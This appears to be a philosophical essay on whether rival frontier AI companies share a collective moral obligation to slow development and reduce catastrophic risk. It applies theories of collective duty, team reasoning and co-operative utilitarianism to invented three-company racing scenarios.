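# Collective moral obligations of competing AI developers to reduce catastrophic risk

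## The competing developers and the question of what they owe

A collective moral obligation is a moral requirement that falls on several agents together, not merely on each of them separately. Philosophers usually introduce the idea with a rescue case. In one from Schwenkenbecher (2019), *Collective Moral Obligations*, two hikers in a remote area find a third lying under a fallen tree. They can lift the tree only by working together, and nobody else is near. Most people agree that the hikers ought to do something, but it is harder to say whose obligation this is, because neither can free the stranger alone.

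Several companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are in a position a little like the hikers'. They are building the most capable AI systems in the world, and some of their own leaders think those systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a very large number of people or does comparable harm. The chance of such an event, called catastrophic risk, depends on what all of the companies do. Unlike the hikers, though, each company has rivals and expects to lose money and position if it slows down and they do not.

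### Who the developers are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch, a research group, estimates how much computing power each used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The estimates are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, but the error ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. Chips are only a rough guide to who is ahead. In Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), a portfolio manager judged that Meta and SpaceXAI had still not caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. It is also unclear exactly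 which companies belong in the group. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* counts six leading Chinese firms, and in October 2026 it placed the best model that anyone can download, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

The total risk depends on all the developers, most plainly because a catastrophe would harm more than the company that causes it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs, and a disaster that starts at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake. In the two-firm model in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger grows with the gap between the more advanced firm's capability and the current state of safety work. If the leader stops, the follower can catch up and advance the frontier.

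On either picture, a single cautious company can reduce the risk only to a limited extent. When one of Gan's three labs adopts the pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls by less than it would under a common rule. The same worry applies across borders. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guess that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. If that estimate is right, the conduct of Chinese developers matters too.

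The companies' choices can change the total risk, not only each company's share of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to picturing AI development as a roll of dice with a set probability of disaster. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Lifland disagrees with him about how much good choices in one country can achieve, but both assume that choices change the odds. Without that assumption, there would be little point in asking what the companies owe.

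### What a collective action problem is

In a collective action problem, every party would prefer that they all did one thing, but each has reason to do another. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a military example. The leaders of a country estimate that a new AI weapon carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, but that without it they have a 99 percent chance of losing a war, so they build it. Their opponents reason the same way and build one too. Even if no one is stupid or malicious, neither side gains much of an advantage and everyone lives with the added danger.

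Companies face a milder version. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that careful development takes time and money, and that companies lose the most by it where being first is worth most, since the first company can tie customers to its product and secure scarce data and researchers. Customers cannot easily tell a safe system from an unsafe one, so they will not reliably pay extra for the careful company's product. The argument requires at least a moderate advantage to being first. Askell and her colleagues, all then at OpenAI, concede that there may be no such advantage, because latecomers can sometimes copy the pioneer's research and do better.

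In Gan's model, each lab keeps the whole benefit of its own speed, including a better chance at the commercial prize, but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The common rule that would serve the labs best would extend this to 69 months. That rule maximises only the labs' joint payoff, so racing leaves them collectively worse off even without counting losses to the rest of humanity. However, the 18 months is an assumption, which Gan takes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and the gap between the two timelines changes with the model's inputs.

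Collective action problems are harder to solve when each party does better by continuing regardless of what the others do than when each would gladly stop if it could count on the rest to stop. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) are in the second situation once the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, since they would then prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. In the laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development partly based on what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. This was a simple game, and a company with a board, a safety team and regulators may act differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety. Legal liability and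 customers who want systems that work can both encourage safety.

The notion of a collective action problem is also of limited use in ethics, because it compares outcomes by the preferences of the parties themselves. Askell and her colleagues treat AI development as a collective action problem if the companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, and they believe many would. Three companies that were content to gamble with other people's lives would have no collective action problem among themselves, since each would be getting what it wants, but the people at risk would still have a complaint. The question of what the companies owe is therefore broader than the question of how they could each get more of what they want, even if the two often have the same answer.

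### Obligation, blame and the final verdict

An obligation is something an agent must do, while responsibility here means being to blame afterwards. (In "responsible AI development", the word means roughly "careful".) Breaching an obligation and deserving blame don't always go together. Suppose a testing firm falsifies its results, and a developer with no way of knowing releases a dangerous model. On one common view, the developer did something it ought not to have done but deserves little blame. A developer that takes a reckless risk deserves a lot of blame even if, by luck, nobody dies.

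The gap between obligation and blame can be even wider for groups than for individuals. If a disaster starts at one company, that company may get most of the blame, even though several companies had an obligation to reduce the total risk. Philosophers therefore tend to treat the two topics separately. The Institute for Futures Studies' (2024) preprints on the ethics of coordination include one paper on how collective duties might rest on individual ones and another on collective blameworthiness. What the developers owe is a question about duties. It arises now, before anything has gone wrong, and a theory of whom to blame later would not answer it.

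Obligations also differ in whether other considerations can override them. I may have promised to meet a friend at noon and then pass a road accident where I am the only person who can help. I should stop and help, but my promise still counts for something, which is why I owe my friend an explanation. Philosophers call an obligation that can be overridden in this way *pro tanto*. An all-out obligation is what I ought to do after weighing everything. Schwenkenbecher limits her account to pro tanto collective obligations, on the ground that any claim about all-out obligations would need a particular moral theory behind it.

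A pro tanto obligation can be outweighed, so showing that the frontier developers have one to slow down together does not show that they must. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for a slowdown but also gives two considerations against it: AI might cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and companies that give up the technology may leave it to authoritarian states. If he is right about either, delay would also harm people, and a final judgment about what developers should do has to take that harm into account.

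### Who, what and at what cost

The claim that "the AI companies" should make AI safe combines three questions, so people can easily disagree with it without noticing which part they dispute.

A single company is a group agent, with a procedure for making and carrying out decisions, but five rival companies form an unorganised group, with no common board or vote. According to Schwenkenbecher's survey, some philosophers think such a group can itself hold an obligation, others think its members hold one jointly, and the most conservative think each member has only a duty of its own to work towards the shared result. Which view is correct affects what each company is obliged to do. Blomberg and Petersson argue in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation* that several agents can have an obligation together without any of them having an obligation to contribute. This contradicts the natural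 assumption that a collective obligation always gives each member obligations as well.

The obligation might require the impartially best outcome, meaning the one that is best when everyone's interests, including the company's, count equally. Or it might require something less, such as keeping the risk to others below some tolerable level. On Schwenkenbecher's definition, agents have a collective obligation to take an option that is available only to them together when each has sufficient reason to rank it highest. This leaves open what the obligation requires, because a shareholder, a patient waiting for a cure and a strict utilitarian may disagree about what counts as sufficient reason.

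The demandingness objection holds that a supposed duty is not a real one if it requires too much sacrifice from whoever must fulfil it. Most people find this objection plausible when the duty falls on a person. Few think, for example, that I must give away everything I own. It is less clear that a corporation can raise the same objection. Collins argues in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* that the obligations of collective agents such as businesses and states are never overdemanding. Even if she is right, her conclusion does not extend to obligations held jointly by a set of rival companies, because the set is not a collective agent in her sense.

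Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. One could hold, for instance, that the companies share a single obligation, that it requires them to bring about the impartially best outcome, and that a company may still refuse to comply if complying would ruin it.

### Three invented companies

An invented example makes the arguments easier to test. In it, three equal companies are the only developers of frontier AI. Each must choose once between racing, which means developing as fast as possible, and pacing, which means holding development to a speed that safety work can match. A company that paces still trains new models. Only the number of companies that race matters, not which ones. A catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive.

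On these assumptions, each percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or 1 percent of eight billion. "Expected" here is a statistical term for the average over the possible outcomes. In the example, either everybody dies or nobody does.

In Version A, every additional company that races adds to the danger.

| Companies racing (Version A) | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
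|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 80 million |
| 1 | 7% | 560 million |
| 2 | 9% | 720 million |
| 3 | 10% | 800 million |

These percentages, like the ones that follow, are judgements or assumptions rather than measurements, but they are not extreme by the field's standards. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey at top AI conferences in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They also quote Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Gan's calculations use 25 and 75 percent for development at full speed.

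Version B adds influence between the companies. Amodei argues that a developer near the front can improve its rivals' safety practices, because they copy its published safety methods and imitate its practices when they lose recruits over them. He admits that the leading company has more of this influence, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is largely his own experience of running Anthropic, which has an interest in the claim, but the example only assumes that such influence is possible. In Version B, a company that holds back while the other two race loses its good influence on them. The figures are two points higher than in Version A when some companies race and others pace, and unchanged when all three make the same choice.

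| Companies racing (Version B) | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 80 million |
| 1 | 9% | 720 million |
| 2 | 11% | 880 million |
| 3 | 10% | 800 million |

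## Whether rival companies can share one obligation

In both versions of the example, the chance of catastrophe falls to 1 percent only if all three companies pace. No company can bring that about alone, so any obligation to do so must belong to the three companies together.

People often talk as if AI developers shared an obligation to reduce catastrophic risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. If that means only that each developer is responsible for its own models, it is an ordinary corporate duty. It is much less clear that separate companies can together have a duty to answer for the total risk.

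### The agency objection

Several philosophers think that it cannot. Wringe (2014), in *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations*, calls their reason the agency objection. Applied to AI developers, it runs:

1. Only agents can have obligations.
2. A set of rival companies is not an agent.
3. So a set of rival companies has no obligations.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks the companies share an obligation must either reject a premise or say that the obligation belongs to the three companies jointly, not to the set of companies as a separate entity.

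In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins defends the first premise by arguing that the purpose of obligations is to guide action, and that only something able to make decisions can take guidance. People make demands of adults, corporations and states, but not of infants or volcanoes. A person with an excuse for breaching an obligation usually still owes something, such as an apology or compensation. A volcano never does, which suggests that it has no obligations rather than an excuse for breaching them. Collins's earlier argument, in *Precis of Group Duties*, was that whoever fulfils a duty acquires moral worth, and that acquiring moral worth takes a decision. Her newer argument doesn't rely on moral worth, because critics produced counterexamples involving it.

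As for the second premise, a single company passes any plausible test of agency. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) defines a group agent as having states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process both and act on them. Peter French's *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984) points to a corporation's internal decision structure, which consists of a chain of command and rules for when a decision counts as the company's own. A frontier developer has all of this. It forecasts what its next model will be able to do, it has goals, and its board can delay a release even if half the staff disagree. Collins requires less formality than either book. On her view, a group can be an agent for as little as a few minutes, and it can make decisions through conversation or by obeying one person.

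Three rival companies each have their own forecasts, goals and procedures. If A decides to pace its development while B and C decide to race, the three have made no joint decision. Collins borrows a test from the philosopher Carol Rovane, under which a group is an agent only if there is a commitment to making its beliefs and preferences consistent overall. Rival companies have no such commitment, and each makes many of its plans to beat the others.

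According to Collins, rivals do not make a joint decision by exchanging conditional commitments. Suppose A announces that it will pace if B and C will, and B and C reply in kind. Rivals can hardly do more without a signed accord. The philosopher David Velleman describes two people who settle in this way whether they will go for a walk. Collins argues that their exchange causes what each of them does but is not a decision that the pair makes. She imagines a driver who resolves to turn left if the car in front does. Two decisions cause that turn, yet nobody would say that the drivers decided on it together. The companies' exchange differs in that it is public and each statement answers another, but Collins replies that a string of messages is still not one decision. She also denies that a group has decided something merely because every member decided the same thing, or because some members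 persuaded the others.

### Blaming strangers

Much of the debate goes back to Virginia Held's *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). In her example, seven strangers are in a subway car when one attacks and strangles another. None of the remaining five could subdue the attacker alone, but two or more very probably could, without serious injury. They do nothing and the man dies. Held thinks we can blame the five as a group, because it was obvious what they should have done. If it had been unclear how to help and they could not agree, she thinks we could still blame the group for failing to organise itself to make a decision. Schwenkenbecher notes that Held absolves the individuals in this second case.

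Schmid argues in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* that strangers can be to blame together, even if nobody has organised them, if they have the right practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. How to pace is less obvious than how to restrain an attacker, though, because companies would have to settle how fast is too fast and how to tell whether a rival is cheating. Held's claim that a group can be to blame for failing to organise therefore fits them better than her claim that it can be to blame for failing to act. To get from that blame to an obligation, we have to assume that nobody deserves blame for omitting something they had no duty to do.

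Wringe thinks the agency objection depends on two claims that nobody has established: that a group needs internal structure to act, and that it must be able to act to have obligations. Some theories of collective action require very little structure, and a group might have an obligation as long as some agents, usually its members, are responsible for fulfilling it.

Wringe's argument for obligations of humanity as a whole begins with a starving woman in a failed state. If she has a right to food, someone must have a duty to ensure she can get it. Her neighbours are starving too, and her government cannot help. Wringe concludes that the duty falls on humanity, since otherwise she would lose that right when she most needed it.

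This argument does not transfer well to AI. It needs a case in which no ordinary agent can help, and a government may well be able to make three companies slow down. It also won't persuade anyone who thinks a right lapses when nobody in particular can fulfil it. Wringe's account of what members owe is more useful. It applies when a group has an obligation whose breach would violate many people's basic rights, and the members are unlikely to fulfil it spontaneously. Each member must then do what it can to promote forms of organisation that would let the group fulfil the obligation. If the developers share an obligation to prevent a catastrophe, each would have to help build whatever they need to coordinate their pace of development.

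### Readiness as organisation enough

Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, asks what each member of a group must do if the group has an obligation. The answer can't be that each must simply do its part, because a tow-truck driver should not hitch up a car if the owner of the company has provided nowhere to take it. It also can't be that each must do its part only if the others are doing theirs, because then three unwilling companies would all be excused.

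Aas bases his answer on a story about the Roman emperor Caligula. Only Caligula's bodyguards can remove him, and only by acting together, but surveillance keeps them from making a plan. A guard who struck alone would suffer horribly. Aas thinks that no guard is obliged to go first, but that the bodyguards as a group ought to remove Caligula. Suppose some of the guards would join in if another began, while others would lose their nerve. All of them are standing idle with the same evidence, but only those who would lose their nerve are failing in their duty. Each guard must therefore be prepared to act if he becomes sure enough that the others will.

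Aas proposes that a group is obliged to do something if and only if its members ought to be ready in this sense and their readiness would make it sufficiently likely that the group does it. The group needs no standing organisation, but being ready includes being willing to remove obstacles. Aas discusses the German officers who might have killed Hitler, too few of whom could signal to one another that they were willing. If only a code of honour against deceiving the secret police stopped them, they should have been ready to give up the code. Companies that conceal their safety plans out of commercial habit would be in a similar position.

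Aas agrees that only agents can act, but he thinks an unorganised group can be one. When people on a beach try to form a human chain and fail to reach a drowning swimmer in time, we say that they tried to save her. Each person tried only to help, knowing that no one could save her alone. Aas concludes that the group tried to save her, and that it is an agent because anything that can succeed by trying is one. Collins objects that if the group's trying just consists in the individuals' trying, we have no reason to add a group that tries. She may well be right, but the people on the beach should do the same things whether or not she is, and so should the companies.

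### Joint ability

Felix Pinkert's *What We Together Can (Be Required to) Do* (2014) defends joint obligations, which are single obligations with several holders. This makes it less important whether the holders together form an agent. For Pinkert, the question is whether they are jointly able to do what the obligation requires. In the simplest case, exactly one pattern of actions stands out as the way to do it, and each holder believes its own part is necessary. He also allows for a less direct joint ability, in which the holders can easily work out who should do what.

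The three invented companies can meet the simple condition because the risk falls to 1 percent only if all of them pace. Actual developers could slow down in many ways, such as testing for longer, limiting the computing power they use or delaying their releases, and no one combination stands out. They would therefore have to rely on the less direct kind of joint ability, and they may struggle to agree on a plan.

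Collins thinks Pinkert's account of ability is too narrow, since a mob may be able to storm a building by many different routes. On her analysis, an unorganised group is able to produce an outcome if each member can act in ways that form part of a group-wide pattern that would robustly secure it. The three companies clearly meet this condition. But she denies that ability is enough for an obligation, which must also be able to guide somebody's decisions. Albertzart (2025), in *Joint abilities*, disputes a more basic claim, the dominant view that a joint ability belongs to several agents as a plurality, and defends a relational account instead.

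### Asking what "we" should do

Schwenkenbecher ties collective obligation to how people reason. Suppose each of the two hikers uses what Schwenkenbecher calls I-reasoning and asks, "What should I do, given what the other does?" Each will conclude that they must help lift the tree if the other helps. If neither moves, neither has violated an obligation, and the third hiker dies. Elon Musk seems to have reasoned this way about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report that he has indicated he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

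In we-reasoning, an agent first asks what is the best outcome everyone could achieve together, and then works out its own part in it. Each hiker sees that lifting the tree together is best and takes hold of the trunk. This does not always require communication. Schwenkenbecher imagines two people in separate rooms, each with a red button. If both press, a person elsewhere goes free, and if neither does, that person will probably die. Neither knows what the other will do, but Schwenkenbecher expects most people to agree that both should press.

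On this account, several agents have a collective obligation when each of them, if conscientious, should reason in this way. They must also be jointly capable of the task, have no overriding obligations, and face no undue burden. Whether they have the obligation therefore depends heavily on their evidence. If one hiker has no reason to think that joint action is best, there may be no collective obligation yet, but the other can create one by calling for help. A developer could do something similar by showing its rivals what it has learned about a danger and saying it is willing to pace. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *Joint Oughts and the Agency Principle*, adds that those who share an obligation may be responsible for coordinating the work and generating the knowledge the group needs.

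The hikers' task is simple, requires little sacrifice and needs doing only once, but none of this is true of the companies' task. Schwenkenbecher accepts that some tasks are too complex for an unorganised group, and says its members may then have no shared obligation, or may have an obligation to organise themselves into a group that can manage the task.

Blomberg and Petersson also appeal to we-reasoning, which they call team reasoning, but they think Schwenkenbecher asks too much of the individuals. In their main case, three children are trapped in a burning building, one in the first room and two in the second. Two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, arrive from opposite sides and cannot communicate. They rescue whoever is in a room if they both go there, but nobody if they go to different rooms.

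| Children saved | Benny goes to the first room | Benny goes to the second room |
|---|---|---|
| Agnetha goes to the first room | 1 | 0 |
| Agnetha goes to the second room | 0 | 2 |

Agnetha and Benny should obviously both go to the second room, but I-reasoning tells each of them only to go wherever the other goes. It doesn't help to assume that each is equally likely to choose either room. That assumption gives the second room the higher expected value, but if both reason this way and know it, each can predict that the other will choose the second room, so the odds aren't equal. Team reasoning avoids the problem because each can see that "we" should save two children.

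Schwenkenbecher would agree up to this point. But suppose Agnetha and Benny each know that the other is too weak-willed to go in, so that it would be pointless for either to reason as a team. Blomberg and Petersson infer that on Schwenkenbecher's account the two have no collective obligation, and they find this hard to believe of two people who could have saved the children. They therefore require only that each has the capacity to see the situation from the group's point of view, not that each has an obligation to use it. On their account, several agents have an obligation to do something together when it would produce the morally best available outcome, they are jointly able to do it, and each has this capacity.

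Whether rival companies can share an obligation depends largely on whether one partner's unwillingness destroys their joint ability. Frank Hindriks thinks it does, and Collins took a similar view in 2019, comparing the willing partner to someone who cannot try to go up the Eiffel Tower because of a fear of heights. Blomberg and Petersson reply that Agnetha's refusal takes away Benny's opportunity to help but leaves his ability intact. A pianist and a flautist are able to play a duet even if both refuse to. Collins's newer paper is closer to this view, because its analysis of ability is meant to stop groups from pleading inability when they merely lack the will. For AI developers, a shared obligation is secure only if this view is right, because otherwise any company could dissolve the obligation by announcing that it would never pace.

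On Blomberg and Petersson's view, Agnetha and Benny have an obligation together even when each knows that the other will not go in. That obligation gives neither of them anything to do, except perhaps to try to persuade the other, so it is much less useful for advising a member of a group than for criticising the group.

### Collins's duty to organise

Collins would reject the idea of a shared obligation but keep the advice. *Precis of Group Duties* divides groups into collectives, coalitions and combinations, and holds that only collectives can have duties. A collective, such as a university, has a group-level procedure for making decisions that can take account of moral considerations. A coalition, such as liberals, has no such procedure, but its members share a goal, know that they share it, and are disposed to work together towards it. Any other set of agents, such as humankind, is a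 combination.

Collins thinks that saying a coalition or combination has a duty implies that each member has a duty to act in response to the others with a view to the outcome. Sometimes the members can do this directly. In other cases they need a body that can decide for all of them, and each then has what she calls a collectivisation duty, a duty to take steps towards forming one. Schwenkenbecher lists Collins's conditions for this duty. It applies only if the outcome is morally pressing and either nobody already has a duty to produce it or too many of those who do are defaulting. Each member must be able to take the steps without an unreasonable burden, and their combined steps must lead to a group that would have a duty to produce the outcome. Finally, the members have no collectivisation duty if other people will succeed in forming a group with a stronger duty. So if governments were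 about to create an effective international regulator, AI companies might no longer have a duty to build a body of their own.

The frontier developers could be either a coalition or a combination. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) collects some of their public commitments to safety. OpenAI's charter, for instance, expresses concern about a race that leaves no time for adequate precautions. So each company knows that the others profess the goal. But the same paper points out that they are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors, so they may not be disposed to work together. The classification matters because Collins thinks that members of a coalition should presume that the others will do their part. Members of a combination should, according to *Group Duties*, the book that the precis summarises, do the best they can given what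 they believe the others will do. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, finds the three categories too rigid for messy social reality and would look first at what the members know. Companies that cooperate on safety research while competing for customers lend her view some support.

Two other objections are more serious. Aas asks what Collins can say about people on a beach who are all too lazy to save a swimmer. None of them could expect to achieve anything by trying to organise the rest, so it is hard to see how each had a duty to try. Collins replies that in real life one can rarely rule out persuading somebody, which seems fair in the case of companies. Blomberg and Petersson ask where the individual duties come from. Intuitively, Agnetha has to signal to Benny because the two of them together ought to save the children, but Collins wants to do without that shared obligation.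 Collins can answer that the pair's ability to save the children is enough to justify each person's duties, without an obligation that belongs to the pair.

Collins is also more cautious than this debate suggests, since she argues only about very large groups, such as humanity or carbon emitters, in *Abilities and Obligations*. She worries that the command "halt climate change" is too remote from anything one person can decide. She allows that joint obligations may be more plausible for two people, and three companies are much closer in number to two people than to humanity.

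### Four groups of developers

None of these arguments was made with AI companies in mind, so the table below is an extrapolation. It shows whether each view allows developers to have an obligation, either as a group or jointly.

| | One company | Three rivals who talk | Three who do not talk | All developers, including Chinese ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Yes | Yes, at least to organise | Only if they could organise or the right action is obvious | Only if they could organise |
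| Wringe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pinkert | Yes | Yes, if they can easily settle on a plan | Only if one plan stands out | Doubtful |
| Schwenkenbecher | Yes | Yes, if the evidence favours pacing | Yes, if the task is simple enough | Doubtful |
| Blomberg and Petersson | Yes | Probably | Only if each can think as a member of the group | Doubtful |
| Aas | Yes | Yes, if readiness would lead to pacing | Only if they could break the silence | Depends on their governments |
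| Collins | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

Wringe, Aas, Schwenkenbecher and Collins all accept that a single company can have obligations, and when three rivals can talk to each other, the disagreement is mostly about wording. Wringe would tell each company to promote organisation, Aas would tell it to be ready and to say so, Schwenkenbecher would tell it to share its evidence, and Collins would tell it to help form a body that can decide. A company that followed any of this advice would end up following most of the rest. It would say publicly that it will pace if the others do, then help to work out what pacing means and who will check. If all three companies refused to do any of this, all four writers would criticise each company. They would disagree only about whether the three had also failed as a group.

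The views differ more when the rivals do not talk. In Version A they still give similar advice, because each company that paces reduces the risk whatever the others do, so even an I-reasoner who cares about the risk will pace. In Version B their advice differs, because a company that expects both rivals to race will raise the risk from 10 to 11 percent by pacing. If the three are a combination, Collins's advice to do the best one can given one's beliefs implies that the company should race for now while it tries to open talks. Aas would let it wait, provided that it is ready to pace and to break the silence. Schwenkenbecher's red-button case suggests that it should pace if it has no idea what the others will do, though she would let it stop reasoning as "we" once it had good evidence that they will race. Wringe holds that if the group has an all-out obligation, each member has a pro tanto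 obligation to do its part, even when the others are not doing theirs. This leaves open what the company should do all things considered.

The reason for the developers' silence also matters. Aas gives the example of beachgoers who share no language and so cannot coordinate a rescue. If they were all ready to help and still failed, he would blame none of them. Frontier developers can talk to one another, so he would not excuse them as easily.

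The five developers and six Chinese firms in Epoch's lists each have managers who can ask what all eleven companies should do. Even with the Chinese developers included, then, the group is not too large and scattered to owe anything, and it should not be treated like humanity in the climate debate. Collins's worry about remote commands applies much less to these companies than to one carbon emitter among billions. Blomberg and Petersson's condition is harder to meet. They cite experiments in which a common fate or face-to-face discussion led people to think as a group. The developers share a common fate, but companies in rival states may have few chances for frank discussion and many reasons to see one another as opponents.

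The bigger problem is that the eleven companies may not be able to halt the race by themselves. Scher and colleagues argue that this would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Aas considers a parallel from the 1930s, when the great powers failed to stop Germany. If internal politics left some of those states unable to do their part, he says, their inaction was very bad but not wrong. The same would hold for the developers if some of them could not slow down without their government's consent. Any obligation would then belong to a larger group that includes the governments, and each company's part in it would include asking its government for that consent.

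## How a group can fail when each company does its best

If the frontier developers share an obligation, alone or together with governments, the most ambitious view of what it requires is that they must do what is impartially best, counting everyone's interests equally. For a group, this means carrying out the best combination of actions that its members could take together. That combination may give members different tasks, and it may be one that nobody expects them to choose. It may also differ from the combination that is best for the members themselves, which is the one the common rule in Gan's model selects.

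Version B of the example shows that a group can fail to reach its best combination even if every member does the best it can.

### Two stable patterns

Suppose that the three companies care about nothing except lowering the risk, so that profit plays no part. Woodard, in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, recommends starting with cases in which nobody's interests conflict, because otherwise we get distracted by doubts about whether an outcome is really best for the group. Each company then faces these figures:

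| What its two rivals do (Version B) | Risk if the company paces | Risk if it races |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 1% | 9% |
| One paces and one races | 9% | 11% |
| Both race | 11% | 10% |

A company should pace unless both rivals race, in which case pacing would raise the risk by a point.

Two patterns are therefore stable, meaning that no company can lower the risk by changing only its own choice. Either all three companies pace or all three race. When all three race, no company is making a mistake given what the others are doing, because each lowers the risk by one percentage point by racing rather than pacing. Together, however, their choices make the risk nine percentage points higher than if all three paced, which amounts to 720 million more expected deaths.

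In Version A, pacing lowers the risk whatever rivals do, so companies with the same motive could not get stuck like this. Version B is closer to the case of Agnetha and Benny, who would be stuck in the same way if both went to the first room.

The bad pattern in Version B is fairly fragile, though. Suppose company A thinks that its rivals will either both pace or both race. Pacing lowers the risk by eight points in the first case and raises it by one point in the second, so A should pace if it gives the first case more than a one in nine chance. Companies that care only about the risk will therefore keep racing only if each is almost 90 percent sure that the others will race.

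### Regan's two requirements

Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) uses a smaller example to criticise act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent has better consequences. Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence the other. The outcome is worth 10 units if both push, 6 if neither does, and nothing if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the best he could given the other's choice, so both have satisfied act-utilitarianism. The outcome is still four units worse than it could have been.

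Regan thinks utilitarians have been trying to satisfy two different requirements. The first is that anyone who follows the correct moral theory should produce the best results open to that individual. The second is that if everyone follows it, they should produce the best results open to them together. Act-utilitarianism meets the first requirement but not the second. It always permits the best pattern of actions, since no single agent could improve on that pattern by acting differently, but it sometimes permits worse patterns as well.

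In response to a similar example, the philosopher J. L. Mackie said that people who know each other to be rational and of goodwill will coordinate on the best outcome. Regan agrees that it is obvious what Whiff and Poof should do, but denies that act-utilitarianism makes it obvious. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, act-utilitarianism requires Whiff not to push either.

Another attempted fix gives each participant an equal share of the credit for what the group achieves. Regan imagines 100 people, any 60 of whom could together produce a benefit worth 50 units. Anyone who stays out can do one unit of good alone. Suppose 59 are already taking part. A sixtieth person would get credit for 50/60 of a unit by joining and for a whole unit by staying out, so under this rule she should stay out, even though the group then loses the 50-unit benefit.

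Requiring everyone to act alike is not enough either. In another of Regan's examples, the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and nothing if neither does. Developers might be in a similar position if, say, the leading company ought to slow down but one far behind need not.

Under Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, each agent first identifies who else is willing and able to cooperate in producing the best results. It then does its part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside it as given. In Version B, three willing companies would all pace, while a company with two unwilling rivals would race. If A and B are willing but C will race whatever they do, A and B should both pace. The risk is then 9 percent, compared with 10 percent if they both race and 11 percent if only one of them paces, so A and B can reduce the risk without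 C, but only if they both pace.

This theory is unusual because it prescribes a way of deciding as well as an act. Regan argues that it has to, and offers a proof that no theory of the form "do the act which..." can guarantee that its followers, however many there are, will produce the best results they could achieve together. But if I should cooperate only with people who are willing, and their willingness depends on mine, it is not clear how anyone gets started. Jonathan Harrison dismissed an earlier version of the idea, by the economist Roy Harrod, as circular or self-contradictory, and Regan takes two difficult chapters to answer him.

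### Dietz and Berkey on whose failure it is

Regan's theory is still about what each agent should do. Frank Jackson's *Group Morality* (1987) suggests that the failure may belong to the agents as a group. Jackson thinks that in such cases "something wrong is done", and that it would be a mistake to treat them as natural misfortunes, like floods (quoted in Dietz, *What We Together Ought to Do*, 2016).

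In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit makes the related claim that an act which harms nobody can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal, neither person changes whether the victim dies, but together they kill him. All-race in Version B is stranger, because each company makes things slightly safer but the three together make them much worse. According to Dietz, Parfit later considered but rejected the idea that a group itself can have reasons to make outcomes better.

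Dietz argues, by eliminating the alternatives, that some reasons to act belong to a group as a whole. His argument is about people, but it carries over to the three companies. When they all race, it seems obvious that they should not. This can't be because each company ought to pace whatever the others do, since pacing alone would raise the risk. Nor can it be because each ought to pace only if the others do, since then none of them has done anything wrong. Parfit suggests about similar cases that each should have proposed that they all pace, but they might all be so stubborn that no proposal would have changed anything. We could then criticise their motives, but that would show only that they should not be the kind of companies that would race, and it still seems obvious that they should not race. On this argument, the reason to pace belongs to the companies as a group.

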